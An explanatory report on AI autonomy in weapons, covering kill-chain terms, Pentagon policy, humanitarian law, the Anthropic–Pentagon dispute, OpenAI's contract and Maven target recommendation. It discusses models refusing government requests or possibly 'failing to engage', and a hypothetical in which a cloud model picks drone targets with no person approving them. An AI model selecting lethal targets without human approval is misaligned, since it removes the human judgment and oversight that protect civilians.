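# AI that is useful for defence but unfit to make lethal decisions alone, and how to define the limit

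## How autonomy in weapons is described, and the law that applies to every weapon

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, plan supply runs, steer drones and suggest targets. Some also own weapons that can pick a target and fire without waiting for a person. A given AI system may be good enough to sort images or plan supply runs but still make too many mistakes, or too serious ones, to attack anything by itself.

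That middle condition lies between two thresholds. At the lower threshold, people do a military task better with the AI than without it. At the upper threshold, the AI performs well enough that a force could let it select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The range between them, for a given task and setting, is the capability band. Governments, AI companies, the Red Cross and campaigners disagree about where the upper threshold lies, and some say no level of performance could reach it. The argument is hard to follow partly because people use the same words for quite different machines.

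### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain, and they divide it in various ways. Five steps are enough here: find an object, identify it, select it as a target, engage it, and assess the result. A machine can take over any of them. Radar finds aircraft, and software identifies them by comparing a radar track or a camera picture with known types. Guidance systems steer a missile to its target, and sensors check afterwards whether the target is still flying.

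Selection is the contested step. Recognising a shape as a tank is a question of fact, but selecting that tank for attack also involves whether it belongs to the enemy, whether its crew is trying to surrender and who is standing next to it. Official usage blurs the distinction between recognition and selection. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection simply as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement".

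Software can also do a lot to find and identify targets without being part of a weapon. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends targets or actions, but does not release a weapon.

### Two weapons from the 1980s

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that defends a warship against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, aboard the carrier Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can carry out the whole kill chain by itself: search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill.

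*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a technical description of the Phalanx gun, describes its two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer program identifies the threat, fires, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. The operator can stop the engagement with a manual override. In manual mode, the program goes only as far as a "recommend fire" signal, and the operator fires. The case for automatic mode is speed, because a ship has less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes guns of this type as built to respond faster than humans can react. The Phalanx is still in use. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported that the destroyer used one in January 2024 to shoot down a missile at that range, which is possible in either mode.

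The HARM, an air-launched missile that a Pentagon council approved for full production in March 1983, homes on the emissions of enemy radars. The U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* says it can attack "with minimum aircrew input". Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, explained how such a missile works in Jordan Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The pilot launches it believing that there is an enemy radar ahead and that the radar is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance before its seeker switches on, detects a radar and guides the missile in. Nobody supervises it after launch, and Horowitz pointed out that the radar might be on top of a school.

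Crews generally cannot recall homing missiles after firing them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official quoted in CNAS (2023), compared these missiles to a police attack dog sent after a suspect and said they had only "limited autonomy".

The practice is older than either weapon. In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that CNAS (2021) counts as the first autonomous anti-ship weapon of its type used in combat. Automated engagement became an ordinary part of many arsenals in about the 1980s, and Horowitz estimates that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since then. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), groups the existing types into air defences, active protection systems (which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle), robotic sentry guns, guided munitions,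 and loitering weapons (which circle over an area until they find a target).

### The Pentagon's three categories, and the loop

The US defence department (the Pentagon), which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025, classifies weapons by what the operator does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the sophistication of the software has little bearing on the classification.

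A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system that an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. The category matters because senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

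In a weapon classed as semi-autonomous, the software may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, provided that the operator decides which targets to attack. Fire-and-forget missiles also qualify if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. A HARM fired at a known radar site therefore counts as semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that also destroys radar emitters, can search an area for emitters that nobody chose beforehand. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* judges it arguably autonomous under the same definitions.

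How the directive applies depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not "any tank of this model". Just Security describes a case that the wording doesn't settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected those targets. The answer may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

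Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe autonomy by the human's place in a loop. A human "in the loop" has to act before the weapon can attack. A human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon attacks without human action or supervision. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories respectively. Under that scheme, switching a Phalanx from manual to automatic moves the sailor from in the loop to on the loop, even though the gun is the same.

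*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, draws the lines differently. It classes the Phalanx as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far behind the machine's. It also calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has selected. In the Pentagon's terms, that rifle has a human in the loop. Besides using terms inconsistently, these sources disagree about whether the power to intervene matters when there is no time to use it.

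Official statements can also be ambiguous about what a human approves. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That could mean that a person approves every target, or only the operation. The official's next claim, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, is more informative because it names the steps.

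### Why "fully autonomous" has no agreed meaning

The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" became widely known in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's models in such weapons. Horowitz thought the company's position was reasonable but the phrase was unhelpful, because nobody knows what it refers to.

The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" as another name for "out of the loop". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* applied a stricter test, reporting that none of the weapons then in use was fully autonomous because people were still involved somewhere along the kill chain. CSIS says both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a weapon and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Those claims are compatible only if "end-to-end" means more than "fully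 autonomous", such as a drone that takes a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. Some people may use "fully autonomous" to mean a machine with something like moral agency, which, as *Warfare* notes, does not exist.

It is also unclear whether "autonomous" describes what a weapon can do or how its owners use it. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. In Libya, government forces used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, according to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer rejects that description and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. Just Security,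 which describes both cases, concludes that autonomy depends on both a system's capacity to act alone and the choice to let it do so.

International definitions are converging somewhat. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a test close to the Pentagon's and also describes the mechanism. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, the ICRC's description is that sensors detect features such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile that people set in advance. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that a UN expert group adopted its own characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026. None of these definitions settles what "fully" autonomous means. Readers usually learn more from knowing which steps the machine performs and when a person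 last chose the target.

### Three kinds of software

Claims about "AI weapons" also slide between programs that work, and fail, in different ways.

Rule-based software applies conditions that engineers have written. A defensive gun might treat a radar contact as a threat if it is closing on the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height. The same input gives the same output, and a tester can read the rules. The program goes wrong when something harmless fits the conditions, such as a friendly aircraft coming in low and fast. Horowitz places the automated weapons of the 1980s in this class, which he calls "good old-fashioned AI".

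Engineers train an image classifier by collecting a large set of pictures, labelling each one "tank" or "not a tank", and adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write down what a tank looks like. The classifier then gives each new picture a score, and people choose the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. Horowitz describes a loitering munition that flies to an area, runs images through such a classifier, and attacks when it classifies one as a Russian tank.

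Most systems of this sort stay fixed after training. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes them from continual-learning systems, which keep learning from new data during use and can drift from the version that testers examined. Even a fixed classifier has no human-readable rule for identifying a tank. Snow, a camouflage net or an odd camera angle may make it fail if the training pictures contained nothing similar. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "distribution shift".

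A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The same model can summarise intercepted messages, write code, interpret a photograph or draft a plan of attack. Developers usually build some randomness into its choice of words, so the same request can produce different answers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and are usually built on a large language model.

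Language models generally run in data centres, whereas the drones that Transformer describes in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a cheap computer. The vision model makes only quick judgements, such as whether an object is a target. Language models are also hard to test because they can do so many different tasks. An examiner can show a tank classifier ten thousand pictures and count the errors. Horowitz finds it much less clear what the equivalent test would be for a language model in a role where mistakes kill.

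The Phalanx's long service is evidence about software that engages fast objects approaching a ship, but it is very weak evidence that a language model could identify a fighter in a street. A chatbot's mistakes are equally weak evidence against a tank classifier. One operation could still combine these kinds of software, using a language model to sift reports and propose an area, a classifier to pick the vehicle, and fixed rules to block any shot outside a boundary. Such combinations are a problem for definitions based only on the drone or the missile. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons at them should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, wherever it runs.

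### The law that applies to every weapon

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon the attacker uses, and Horowitz gives the bow and arrow as an example. Three of the law's rules matter most for autonomous weapons. A 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions sets them out, and countries that never joined it, including the United States, accept the core of these rules as binding custom.

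Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. A crew may fire on an enemy tank but not on the tractor in the next field. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage that the attacker anticipates. For example, a commander may not destroy a single parked ammunition lorry if the only way to do so is to bring down the crowded apartment block beside it.

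The rule of precautions requires attackers, before and during a strike, to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, warn people where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, if the workers at an arms factory go home at six and nothing is lost by waiting, the planners should strike at night.

These duties fall on people and states. The person who fires a missile, the commander who orders the strike and the state they serve can all break the law, but the missile cannot. The Department of Defense directive likewise requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to comply with the law of war. Critics see a gap in responsibility, because a machine has no guilty intent for a court to punish and it may be unfair to blame an operator for something the machine did unpredictably. *Warfare*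 describes this worry and the usual reply, that a person still decided to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool.

The machine's abilities still matter to the law indirectly, because people have to judge in advance whatever the machine cannot, through their choice of where, when and against what to use it. The rules do not require the machine itself to understand context and tell combatants from civilians, although *Warfare* suggests that nobody could use such a machine otherwise. A HARM cannot recognise a school, but pilots can use it lawfully by establishing beforehand what is at the site. Judging in advance is fairly easy for a Phalanx at sea, since very little civilian traffic flies low towards a warship at missile speed. It is much harder for a weapon sent into a town to look for fighters, because the commander would have to weigh the danger to civilians against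 the value of the target before anyone had seen those civilians or chosen the target.

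## The claim that AI can be useful for defence and still unfit to kill on its own

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known version of this claim on February 26, 2026, a day before a deadline the Pentagon had set him. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US armed forces and intelligence agencies already used his company's model Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But he would not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

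He also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. That refusal rests on civil liberties, so a more capable model would only strengthen the case for it, whereas the case for his refusal on weapons is largely about whether the model is ready and could weaken as models improve.

### The argument step by step

Amodei's reasoning about weapons has five premises:

1. Frontier models already help people with defence work such as intelligence analysis and planning.
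2. Some autonomy in weapons is valuable, and full autonomy may become necessary.
3. Frontier models are not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.
4. Fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight, and the necessary guardrails do not exist yet.
5. A company should not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians.

He concludes that Anthropic should supply Claude for defence but, for now, hold it back from fully autonomous weapons.

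The reliability premise is about the model, so better training could make it false. Amodei said he had offered, without success, to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The oversight premise is about the rules and institutions around a weapon, which better training can't fix. Either premise, combined with the duty not to supply a dangerous product, is enough to support the refusal, so a critic has to answer both.

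The oversight premise is the vaguer of the two. Amodei wrote that without oversight these weapons cannot exercise the "critical judgment" that trained troops show every day. Oversight could mean a person watching each attack, in which case the weapon is no longer fully autonomous. It could also mean testing rules, clear responsibility and limits on who may order such weapons to do what, all of which are possible for a fully autonomous weapon. An essay Amodei published in January 2026 suggests the second, institutional meaning. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the litigation that followed, the essay called for guardrails on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If that is the worry, a more accurate weapon could be more dangerous, because it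 would serve an abusive government better.

Amodei's statement offers little evidence for the reliability premise. He gave no error rate, named no test and did not say what result would satisfy him. The California court quotes an email in which he told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Neither side disputed that language models can produce output at odds with their developers' goals, or that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Transformer draws a comparison with Waymo, which collected data from millions of miles of driving, tested its driverless cars under human oversight, and still runs them only in carefully mapped places. Nobody had done the equivalent for general-purpose models on a battlefield.

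This suggests that nobody could show the models were reliable enough, which is a slightly weaker claim than Amodei's that they were not. The weaker claim is probably enough reason for a company to decide against putting its product in a weapon.

### What the Pentagon demanded

US agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

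In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. By the California court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a security risk and also to invoke the Act on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

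Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made it formal on March 3 under two laws.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was about who should make military decisions. In his post announcing the designation, he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected in a memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also saw a practical danger. He said Anthropic's leaders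 told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines, and a commander under attack could hardly wait for that. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policy.

The Pentagon's other argument is that existing rules are enough. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, described those rules in his interview with Schneider. Directive 3000.09 covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance on the use of force, which follows from treaty obligations, makes commanders and operators responsible for distinction and proportionality. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to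 Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he claimed a supplier's right to decline some uses of its product. He also had a fair answer to the point about existing rules, which is that software may perform a lawful task badly. The law holds commanders responsible for a careless attack, but it sets no minimum standard for a program's performance.

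Testing has to determine the pass mark, and on this point the court record helps the Pentagon. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, or that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Setting the upper threshold requires both Anthropic's greater knowledge of how Claude fails and the Pentagon's greater knowledge of the work it wanted done.

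### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under one of the two laws go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

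The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Judge Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that it involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

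The judges also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when he rejected the contract term.

The difference comes partly from the wording of the two laws. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the law in Judge Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive acts.

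Neither court decided whether Claude is fit to control a weapon. But according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". A useful measure of fitness would have to count both kinds of unreliability, the mistakes in an attack that Amodei feared and the refusals to attack that worried the Pentagon.

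As of early December 2026, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is still in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns contractors that they may have to report any use of Anthropic's products in government work and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to early December mention no decision.

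Emil Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models in its Iran campaign even after the talks collapsed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement, and the California court's account of the negotiations supports Amodei.

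### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the Pentagon to let the system independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause may add very little, because Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Transformer points out, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, which protects against later loosening but not against gaps that already existed.

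OpenAI puts more weight on where its models run. It provides them only through the cloud (data centres reached over a network) and keeps them off "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. It argues that the agreement therefore rules out powering fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment". OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. Amodei reportedly called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

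On paper, OpenAI has more technical control over its models on military systems than Anthropic had over Claude, because it can update its safeguards while the Pentagon is using the model, whereas Anthropic could not change Claude after delivery. So the fear that a supplier might interfere during an operation can't easily explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The obvious difference is that OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

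### Whether a model in the cloud can run an autonomous weapon

Horowitz has some sympathy for the cloud argument. He says effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links, which a model that runs only in a data centre needs. In his view, a system that cannot operate at the edge cannot be in an autonomous weapon.

This argument works for a drone deep in territory where the enemy jams radio signals. It also shows that, under OpenAI's terms, nobody will install one of its models in a missile. But it conflates contact with a person and contact with a computer. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system depends on whether an operator intervenes after activation, wherever the software runs. Software in a data centre could control a gun at a border post over a buried cable, with no person in between. Horowitz himself mentions Ukrainian work on drones that trail kilometres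 of fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming.

A model can also choose a target well before a drone hits it. Suppose fifty drones send pictures of a battlefield to a frontier model in a data centre. The model picks fifty vehicles, assigns one to each drone and sends the drone that vehicle's position and picture. A small image classifier aboard each drone then guides it to the vehicle, even if the enemy jams the link in the last kilometre. No person has chosen any of the targets, even though none of the drones carries a frontier model. If an operator had chosen them, the Pentagon would class the drones as semi-autonomous. Because the cloud model chose them, the model and the drones together behave as an autonomous weapon system. CSIS's proposal to count target-selecting software as a weapon system in its own right would cover this case.

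The fifty drones are hypothetical, but reports collected by Transformer make the arrangement plausible. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic rejected OpenAI's distinction between cloud and edge. The magazine called the line between them "less a wall and more of a gradient" because drone networks can include data centres. A source with knowledge of the companies' negotiations told The Verge that most decisions leading up to a strike involve running powerful algorithms in the cloud first. The D.C. Circuit described a deployment in which Claude would identify a military target, determine that the criteria for attack were met and launch the strike.

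A shared model could make some errors worse. Fifty drones with copies of one classifier have the same blind spots, but they may not all fail together because they look at different scenes. If a single model directs all fifty and is wrong about where the front line runs, it can send them all to the wrong side at once.

Cloud deployment lets the supplier watch for misuse and cut off access, which it can't do with a model on a captured or disconnected drone. The Verge's source doubted that this would go far enough, saying that OpenAI's classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a target before the strike, and that the contract would not let them block an action the government considered legal. The deciding question in the fifty-drone case is whether someone approves each target after the model proposes it and before the drone attacks, and where the model runs doesn't determine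 that.

### Whether anyone had asked

Horowitz agrees with Amodei that language models are not ready for autonomous weapons, but he finds the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" unclear. Amodei describes them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", but the radar-hunting Harpy drone arguably fits that description without containing a language model. Amodei's objection makes more sense as one about software, that frontier models should not yet select and engage targets.

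Horowitz also complains that the quarrel was needless. As far as he knew, the Pentagon had not tried to get Anthropic to develop autonomous weapons based on language models, and he found it hard to imagine such a weapon passing the Pentagon's own review. The Pentagon's statement about its intentions fits this account, as does Amodei's remark that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not held up the military's use of Claude. Early in 2026, however, the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, and Transformer says that Anthropic reportedly made a pitch. A language model in such a swarm might only turn spoken orders into commands, though, which need not include choosing targets.

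If Horowitz is right, the dispute was about a request the Pentagon might make one day. It still mattered, because a licence for all lawful uses covers future requests. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas made a similar point at a hearing in May, saying it hardly mattered which model the court considered because AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". By the same reasoning, Amodei's judgement about reliability applies only to the models of February 2026, and someone would have to make it again for each new one.

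### An exact definition of the capability band

The capability band makes Amodei's claim more precise. The definition here is a working one and has no standing in law or military doctrine.

Take one task, such as finding and destroying tanks, and one setting, such as open desert in daylight against an enemy who jams radio links. The setting includes the people who work with the AI and the rules they follow. Let *q* be how well the AI performs at that task in that setting, with higher numbers meaning better performance. The lower threshold, *L*, is the lowest *q* at which the AI makes people better at the task, and the upper threshold, *U*, is the lowest at which a force could let it attack without approval of each target. The AI is in the band when

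*L* ≤ *q* < *U*.

Experiments can find *L*, at least in principle. *U* also depends on how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it, which is why people argue about *U*. Using a single number, *q*, for performance is a simplification. An AI might rarely miss a tank but often mistake a lorry for one, so *q* has to combine different kinds of error, and people will weigh them differently.

Amodei's statement is incomplete under this definition, because he said that Claude was useful for some tasks (intelligence analysis and planning) and unfit for others (selecting and attacking targets). To place Claude in the band for attacking tanks, he would also have to show that it helps people attack tanks, for example by recommending targets to them. Some of the work he listed may have no meaningful upper threshold, because it doesn't involve attacking anything.

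It also separates his two reasons. On the reliability premise, *q* is below *U* even in a setting with good oversight. The oversight premise is about the setting, and on its strongest reading, no value of *q* is high enough for an AI to be fit to kill on its own while the guardrails are missing. Building the guardrails would create an upper threshold, which a better model might then reach.

The band between the accuracy at which an AI becomes useful and the accuracy at which it could be allowed to attack alone differs from task to task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI starts to help tank crews in the desert when it identifies 80% of vehicles correctly, and that their commanders would let it attack alone at 99%. In a town where fighters and civilians mix, the same program might also start to help at 80%, by pointing out people for a soldier to look at more closely. But the commanders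 might insist on 99.99% before letting it attack anyone, so the band would be wider. The program would probably also score lower in the town, because people are harder to tell apart than vehicles.

For some tasks, the band between being useful and being fit to fire alone may be empty. When a missile is closing on a ship, advice from software may reach the crew too late to use, in which case the software can improve the defence only by firing the gun itself. If the standard for allowing that is Horowitz's, that a system should be as good as or better than existing weapons, then software good enough to help is also good enough to fire. A stricter standard would open a band in which the software would protect the ship better than the crew could, but the navy would not yet allow it to fire.

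Other people hold that no machine may ever make such decisions, however well it performs. If they are right, no value of *q* counts as *U*, and the band has no upper limit. Better AI would be more useful to the people who approve attacks, but it would never qualify to attack on its own. Amodei cannot consistently hold that view, because he thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence. His position commits him to an upper threshold, which he did not specify.

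## AI that recommends targets for people to approve

The lower threshold is easier to study than the upper one, because armed forces already use decision-support systems that propose targets for a person to approve or reject. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and probably has about 80,000 now.

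### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven combines drone and satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version used by US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

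Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as aircraft and tanks. When a model finds a likely match, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that Maven also draws on military databases of possible targets, which intelligence staff compile before and during a conflict.

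Once a user selects a target, another algorithm uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft or missile units that could hit it. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites. Software helps with every step of the kill chain, but a person has to click to move to the next one. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets.

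Centcom says it uses AI to generate "points of interest". Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, explained in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that this is military jargon for everything that comes before a decision to target. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the phrase in 2022 for the target locations it sent to Ukraine, to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. The corps sent 267 on its busiest day.

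Palantir connected Claude to classified networks in late 2024, but accounts differ on what it does inside Maven. CSIS describes language models that answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that Claude scans and summarises documents. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on that coordinates other software and does not recommend targets itself. But according to Responsible Statecraft, the Washington Post reported that Maven "powered by Claude" had proposed hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority.

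These accounts may be compatible. A planner could ask Claude for the most important radar stations in a region, and Claude could pass the request to a database and a ranking program and present the results. An engineer would say the other programs made the recommendation, but the planner would see a single ranked list. If there was time to strike only the first fifty entries, the ranking would largely determine which fifty stations were struck.

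### Fewer people, less time, and little about accuracy

The best public evidence that Maven is useful comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the cell the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. If that result holds outside exercises, Maven is well past the lower threshold for organising strikes.

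The result is mostly about efficiency, however, which was also how the general in charge measured the project's progress. The exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, could show how fast a small team can process a list, but they are a poor test of how often the team would mistake a home for a barracks. Army leaders also hoped that units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 shared that work equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

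An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but offers no measurement of either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, calls Maven the clearest example of automated recognition improving accuracy. The study the group cites for Maven's benefits dates from 2016, the year before Project Maven began.

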